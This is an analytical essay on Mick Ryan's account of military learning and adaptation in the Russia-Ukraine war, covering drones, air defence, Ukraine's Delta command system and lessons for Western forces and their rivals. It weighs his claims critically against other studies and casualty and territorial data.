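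Russian mobilisation has limits too. The introduction to the Lowy Institute's *The West's systemic failure to learn from modern war* (2026), a podcast with Ryan, describes Russia's defence industry as having plateaued. The Egmont Institute's *Beyond Lessons Learned*, a study of how Russia turns battlefield experience into standard practice, identifies a "political ceiling" above which the country cannot correct its strategy. RUSI's *Russia's Selective Adaptation* contrasts flexible Russian tactics with rigidity at the operational level.

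These accounts nearly reverse Ryan's picture of 2024, in which Russian units adapted slowly but Russia adapted well at the strategic level. Part of the difference is that Russian units have improved. The rest is that Ryan defines strategic adaptation broadly, to include both a country's production and its leaders' political aims. Russia adapted its production very well, but Putin kept the same aims.

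### Adaptation against mass

Many analysts would say that manpower and munitions decide a long war of attrition, and that adaptation matters only at the margin. Michael Kofman's study of Russian adaptation in 2023, for the Carnegie Endowment, offers some support both for this view and for the view that adaptation matters more. He found that the mobilisation of 300,000 men and higher arms production made Russian learning possible. An army that can barely hold its line has few troops to spare for experiments. The new men closed gaps and stabilised the front but did not restore Russia's ability to attack, and its forces remained rigid in their tactics.

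Mass also mattered more to Ukraine's early successes than a story about nimble adaptation would suggest. In an essay that Low (2023) reposted as *The Reason Ukraine Has Benefited From a Strategy of Attrition*, Kofman and Franz-Stefan Gady write that Ukraine prefers to wear the enemy down with artillery and then manoeuvre. They argue that the manoeuvre succeeded because so much attrition came first. They also thought better coordination between infantry, armour and artillery could give Ukraine an edge in quality.

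Ryan warned that Russia might have a significant edge in 2024 because it had more weapons, more men and, in his view, better strategic learning than Ukraine. The year was a fair test of that warning, and these advantages did not produce a breakthrough. *Innovation and Adaptation* (Bolton and Nagl, 2026), a US Army War College study of 2024, found minimal territorial gains. The losses of life and equipment were greater than any in Europe since the Second World War, and most were Russian.

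Bolton and Nagl conclude that each year of the war has reinforced the principles of mission command, under which a commander sets the aim and subordinates decide how to achieve it. This fits Ryan's argument for decentralised armies. But one would also expect a stalemate if both sides learned at about the same speed and defending was much easier than attacking.

These explanations are hard to choose between because nobody has a good independent measure of how fast an army learns. Ryan often judges learning by its results, so using better learning to explain those results would be circular. A better measure would be how long each step in the cycle takes, such as spreading a remedy from one brigade to the rest of the army. Ryan's figures for Ukrainian drone units are a start, but a fair comparison would need the same figures for Russian units.

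By late 2026 Ryan was making his case largely in terms of attrition. In *Ukraine's push for lethality* (2026), he explains why Ukraine set a target of 50,000 Russian casualties a month, well above the 30,000 to 35,000 men Russia normally recruits. He reports that the Ukrainian armed forces reached the target, and he credits methods that combine drones, digital command and better use of data. On this account, learning affects how many soldiers each side loses, and manpower determines how long it can sustain those losses. This is easier to defend than the claim that adaptation alone decides wars.

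The casualty figures behind it may be unreliable. Ryan cites estimates of over 410,000 Russian casualties in 2026 and around 35,000 Ukrainian ones, a ratio of more than eleven to one. His report a year earlier put the ratio at between two and four to one. He also repeats Zelensky's statement that 62% of Russian casualties are deaths. At 50,000 casualties a month, that would mean about 1,000 Russians killed every day, while Gentile and Radin put daily deaths at more than 300. If the true number of deaths is close to theirs and most of the wounded return to duty, Russia can still replace its losses.

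Territorial gains are easier to check than casualty counts. Ryan puts Russia's total over the six months to late November at less than 100 square kilometres, so Russia has not yet learned how to advance at a useful speed, even if it has learned other things.

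## Drones, precision strike and digital networks, and the lessons for Western forces

Russia gains so little ground partly because drones now spot most movement near the front, and a strike often follows quickly. Ryan discussed the technology behind this in December 2022, in the newsletter post that Low reprinted. He identified three contests, over armour, air defence and drones, and all three have changed since.

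The grouping of drones, precision strike and digital networks comes from the post, but the book covers parts of all three. Shahid describes the book's account of how Russia changed its use of tanks, and Coyle notes that the later chapters cover Ukraine's integrated air defences and uncrewed systems.

### Armour against precision weapons

Ryan noted in the post that armies have pitted armoured vehicles against anti-tank missiles since the Arab-Israeli wars. In 2022 Ukrainian infantry ambushed Russian vehicles with guided missiles such as the American Javelin. Ryan did not think the tank was obsolete, and he expected missile teams to find it much harder to survive against an enemy that combined its armour with drones and predictive software.

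Small attack drones then took over much of the missile's role. The usual type is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, which a pilot steers using video from its camera. Russia added cages to its tanks and kept many of the tanks farther back, using them as long-range guns.

By 2025 Ukrainian crews were also keeping their vehicles out of sight. In his SCSP report, Ryan quotes two RUSI researchers on how the crews operate. A vehicle waits in a protected hide, drives out to break up an assault, and returns before the Russians can target it. This works because an FPV drone takes time to arrive.

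Russia responded by landing drones beside roads, where they wait for passing vehicles. It also extended their range. A Ukrainian commander near Kostiantynivka said Russian drones had once hit targets two or three kilometres away and were now consistently hitting them at 15 kilometres. Ryan was right that tanks would survive, but they are used much less to break through enemy lines, which is what armies bought them for.

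### Air defence against aircraft and missiles

At the start of the war, Russia jammed Ukraine's air defences, confused them with decoys and destroyed many of their radars, so fighter pilots in old MiG-29s did most of the defending in the first weeks. Ukraine then rebuilt the network, and by December 2022 Russian pilots were reluctant to fly over the country.

Russia turned to missiles and to the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies a long distance and explodes on its target. Near the front, it increasingly used glide bombs, which aircraft can release from a safer distance. Digging in protects Ukrainian infantry from drones, but a glide bomb can bury a well-built position, and leaving it exposes them to drones again.

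The contest over the Shahed is largely about cost, since a defender who fires an expensive missile at every cheap drone will run out of missiles. Ukraine formed mobile gun teams, pooled its detection data in regional centres and developed interceptor drones that cost less than the Shaheds they destroy. Russia kept changing its routes, mixed decoys with armed drones and fitted new antennas to resist false navigation signals. It also built versions that fly higher and faster, which made Ukraine rely more on expensive missiles again.

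Ryan reports that Russia launched between 3,000 and 5,000 drones a month towards Ukraine in 2025. He compares this with 360 a month in 2024, but the 2024 figure counts only Shaheds fired at Kyiv, so the comparison does not show how much the attacks grew. Russia planned to build up to 5,000 of its own version of the Shahed a month in 2025, which would roughly sustain the 2025 launch rate if its factories met the target.

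### Ukraine's long-range strikes

Ukraine has given Russia a similar problem. Its first strikes on Russian airbases, in December 2022, did little damage, but Ryan saw at the time that they would force Moscow to choose between protecting its bases and supplying the front.

During the period the book covers, Ukraine also gained Storm Shadow, a British cruise missile that the UK said in May 2023 it was supplying. Most of the growth in Ukraine's long-range strike capability came later. In August 2024 Ukraine announced the Palianytsia, a rocket drone with a range of 500 to 700 kilometres. Five months later it announced a drone that could carry a 250-kilogram warhead more than 2,000 kilometres. In June 2025, in Operation Spiderweb, Ukrainian agents launched drones from inside Russia and destroyed bombers at several bases.

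Some of these strikes help the army directly by hitting headquarters and ammunition, while others target oil refineries and arms plants. By mid-2025, Ukraine's uncrewed boats had damaged or destroyed at least 15 Russian naval vessels, which helped Ukraine resume grain exports.

Ryan finds Ukraine's adaptation here more notable than Russia's because Ukraine started with almost nothing. This is a fair judgement of how much each side learned, though Russia can still launch far more strikes.

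### Drones against counter-autonomy

In 2022 Ryan described counter-autonomy, the means of detecting and defeating drones, as a "lagging capability" and wanted systems cheap enough to deploy widely. The main defence was electronic warfare, which can jam the radio link between pilot and drone or feed the drone a false position.

Drone makers got round jamming with fibre-optic control. The drone trails a thin cable that carries the video and the pilot's commands, so there is no radio link to jam and little for a detector to pick up. In 2025 these were still a small proportion of all drones, so jamming remained useful. Other drones can guide themselves over the last stretch if the link fails. Defenders have therefore also turned to physical means, including interceptor drones and automated machine guns. Ryan compares this process to co-evolution in biology, where two species keep changing in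 response to each other.

Drones seem to be well ahead of counter-drone systems for now. Ukraine claims that drones destroy more than 80% of enemy targets, according to a January 2026 Defense News headline listed on CSIS's *Mick Ryan* page. In his 2025 CSIS article, Ryan had already urged caution about such figures because much of the data comes from drone units, which are always looking for resources. He also wondered whether counter-drone systems might reach parity with drones in many future conflicts.

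In *War*, a 2025 ChinaTalk interview, Ryan said that drones had mostly extended what armies already do, and that somebody still has to take the ground. He advises Skydio, an American drone maker, so this scepticism goes against his commercial interest.

### Delta, GIS Arta and the need to disperse

A drone that finds a target is of little use if the target moves before the gun crews learn where it is. In a traditional army, an observer radios a headquarters, the staff mark a map, and a request passes through several more people before anyone fires.

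Delta, Ukraine's digital command and control system, removes much of that delay:

1. A soldier, a drone crew or an analyst with a satellite image reports an enemy position.
2. The position appears on a shared live map, often with a picture, where commanders at several levels can see it at once.
3. A commander assigns a weapon that is within range. GIS Arta, a separate program, does this job for artillery by matching targets to available guns.
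4. A drone watches the strike and reports whether it needs correcting or repeating.

Ukraine developed Delta with NATO's help before the invasion. It began as a map and now also streams drone video, helps analyse it and carries messages between units. According to Shahid, the book describes a kind of democratisation, because even junior soldiers can add to the common picture. The article *Mosaic Warfare In Ukraine* likens the same methods to "mosaic warfare", in which many cheap, dispersed systems do the work of a few expensive ones.

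Truck columns and large headquarters are attractive targets, and faster strikes may leave them only minutes to move once a drone has found them. According to Shahid, Ryan concludes that forces must respond by dispersing and finding ways to hide. Ukrainian troops dig in, use decoys and keep fewer people in any one place. But dispersed soldiers are harder to command, supply and evacuate, and an attacker who never concentrates will struggle to break through.

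Dispersion may also be losing some of its value. An article in Small Wars Journal notes that Ukrainian forces reported high numbers of drone kills from October to December 2025, after the Russians had fully adopted dispersed tactics. One possible reason is that drones are now cheap enough to use against individual soldiers. The article concedes that the data lack the detail to settle the matter, and nobody has compared the survival of large and small groups in similar attacks.

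Forces can still hide to some extent. Ryan told ChinaTalk that the battlefield is highly visible but not transparent, and cited a Russian penetration of some 20 kilometres near Pokrovsk in 2025. Ukraine had surprised Russia in the same way when it invaded the Kursk region in 2024.

### Three changes in the character of war

In his conclusion, Ryan sees "innovative combinations of old and new warfare techniques" (p. 220, quoted in Klug). He singles out three, which Rocky Mountain Navy locates on pages 220 to 225.

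The first is meshed civil-military intelligence. Coyle explains that intelligence agencies released their analyses on an unprecedented scale while commercial satellites gave the public images of the war, so armies, journalists and amateur analysts could work from some of the same material. The drawback is dependence on companies. A December 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment found that private firms manage, and in some cases dominate, the digital infrastructure that armed forces rely on. A government that fights this way needs to know what happens if a supplier withdraws.

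The second change Ryan describes is strategic influence operations, or attempts to shape what foreign governments and publics believe. Ukraine's early success with these operations won it weapons, but their importance is easy to exaggerate. Two American specialists on China, whom Ryan quotes in the SCSP report, found that some commentators had at first treated information as decisive in the war. Later discussion in China accepted that information has to work together with physical force.

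The last items on the list are autonomy and counter-autonomy. Most of the drones used in 2022 and 2023 had little autonomy, since a pilot steered them throughout the flight. Even in 2025, according to a CSIS study that Ryan cites, developers still had to get drones to fly in coordinated swarms and to extend autonomy to vehicles on land and at sea.

Ryan calls machines and information vital but says "it is humans who decide how these are used, where, when" (page 11, quoted by Hoffman). The same claim applies to artificial intelligence, one of the technologies Hoffman finds in the book, along with Starlink satellite internet, rockets and drones. The claim was hardly controversial in 2023, but it is a useful reminder that two armies with similar equipment can get very different results from it.

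### Five observations for future war

The half of the book on adaptation ends with five observations, which Coyle lists. They are narrower than the seven on strategy, and each calls for practical action by Western forces.

1. **Armed forces must build a learning culture before a war.** An officer who reports that an exercise failed should get a hearing rather than a bad evaluation. Ryan later criticised appraisals written only by superiors, which tend to miss openness to new ideas and willingness to take risks.
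2. **Adapting does not always make a force more effective.** Somebody has to check whether a change works. In April 2024 Iran attacked Israel with 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles, much as Russia had been attacking Ukraine. Israel and its allies largely defeated the attack.
3. **Technology is only part of adaptation.** In *The West's Intellectual Deficit in Modern War* (2025), Ryan argued that the front had become more static because both sides were fighting a 21st-century war with 20th-century ideas. A Western army that buys drones will also need new units, training and methods of command.
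4. **Forces must find good uses for new technology sooner.** Coyle contrasts Ukraine's quick use of commercial parts with the "ponderous" procurement of most Western forces. Ryan went further in *The Adaptation Battle Intensifies*, written in March 2025, and called the pace of change "largely incomprehensible" to most Western politicians and defence buyers. An army at peace has no enemy to test its equipment against every week, but it can buy in smaller batches and leave room for changes.
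5. **The contest between lethality and dispersion will continue.** This applies well behind the front too. *The military learning deficit in the West*, another of Ryan's articles, opens with an attack in 2023 on a Russian A-50 radar aircraft parked near Minsk, 200 kilometres from the Ukrainian front. Western air forces that keep costly aircraft in the open at a few large bases have the same weakness.

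### Which lessons transfer

In Ryan's terms, these lessons are not "learned" until an institution acts on them. Nicole sets out the book's advice on choosing among them. Ryan warns that it is hard to tell what is peculiar to this war from what applies more widely, and that usually only hindsight can settle it. He still thinks almost all his observations have general value, including those on leadership, logistics, alliances and air defence. He also advises armies to look for problems that neither side has solved, which they would miss by copying the eventual winner.

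Ryan has since become more specific about which lessons might not transfer. In the ChinaTalk interview he discussed four filters for applying Ukraine's experience to Taiwan: distance; terrain and vegetation; weather; and the political setting and the enemy's capabilities. Small drones may be less effective in jungle and heavy rain, for example, and the naval war in the Black Sea is a poor guide to the Pacific. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Translating Ukraine Lessons for the Pacific Theatre* likewise recommends adjusting the lessons to the region's politics and geography.

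Ryan told ChinaTalk that Ukraine "is not the future of war" and that perhaps 90% of its lessons were old ones relearned. This leaves his own list open to an objection. In the SCSP report, he quotes the historian Joseph Stieb's argument that highly specific lessons rarely fit a new case, while lessons general enough to fit are often banal. "Build a learning culture" is close to banal. The observation about dispersion is more useful because an air force can check whether it has followed the advice by counting its aircraft shelters.

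### What China, Iran and North Korea are learning

Ryan writes that China's armed forces are also watching the war and "probably learning", and that they will want to review their doctrine for a war against the United States and its allies (pp. 117–118). They did the same after the 1991 Gulf War, which shocked them into decades of modernisation.

By 2025 Ryan saw China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as a "learning and adaptation bloc". His clearest example is the North Korean force that fought in Kursk. In late 2024 it attacked in large groups, with little help from artillery or drones, and suffered badly. By February 2025 it had changed its formations, learned to avoid and destroy drones, and coordinated its fire support. Its losses were heavy, at about 4,000 dead and wounded by Ryan's estimate, but North Korea could now teach at home what the force had learned.

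Iran supplied Russia with Shahed drones and their design, and received electronic warfare equipment and help with satellites. Chinese researchers have concluded that a long war could erode America's technological lead and make industrial capacity decisive. Given the state of their munitions industries, Western governments ought to worry about that more than about any single drone.

Ryan claims that when one member of the bloc learns, all of them can, but his own evidence suggests that they share less freely. He cites allegations that Chinese hackers broke into Russian military databases to study the war, which they would have little need to do if Russia were telling China everything. He also quotes the China specialist Joel Wuthnow, who cautions that lessons from Ukraine may change China's forces without changing its decisions about whether to use them.

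### The 2025 recommendations and an earlier failure

Ryan addressed the SCSP recommendations to the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Several turn the book's observations into policy proposals. He recommended that senior officers say how much risk and failure they will accept, and that the services consider candidates' attitudes to risk and innovation when choosing leaders. He also recommended that the department study how Ukraine and Russia got better at learning, and plan separately for adaptation in peace, in war and during the shift between them.

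Other recommendations go beyond the book's five observations. Ryan wants the United States and its partners to exploit weak points in the relationships between China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. He suggests AI tools to collect scattered lessons and analyse them faster, and proposes an Indo-Pacific counterpart to NATO's lessons-learned centre. Ryan advises SCSP itself and an Australian defence venture capital company, as his biography in the report discloses, so he has some stake in faster adoption of new technology.

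The US Army's training command asked the Army War College to draw lessons from the war, and Bolton and Nagl's work on the war in 2024 is part of that effort. They cite an encouraging precedent, General Donn Starry's study of the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, which helped shape the Army's AirLand Battle doctrine. But the Army did not adopt that doctrine until 1982, and drone tactics in Ukraine change far faster.

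Ryan also describes a less encouraging 2012 review by the US Joint Staff, which covered a decade of operations, mainly in Iraq and Afghanistan. It found that units had adapted and that the services had many organisations collecting lessons. But those organisations mostly kept to their own channels, and the lessons rarely spread across the whole force.

This is a reason to doubt that another collection centre would be enough. Ryan proposes linking his centre to the head of Indo-Pacific Command, who could pass its findings quickly to forces in the region. But that commander does not run the services' training or buy most of their equipment, so the centre would still need the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines to act on them.
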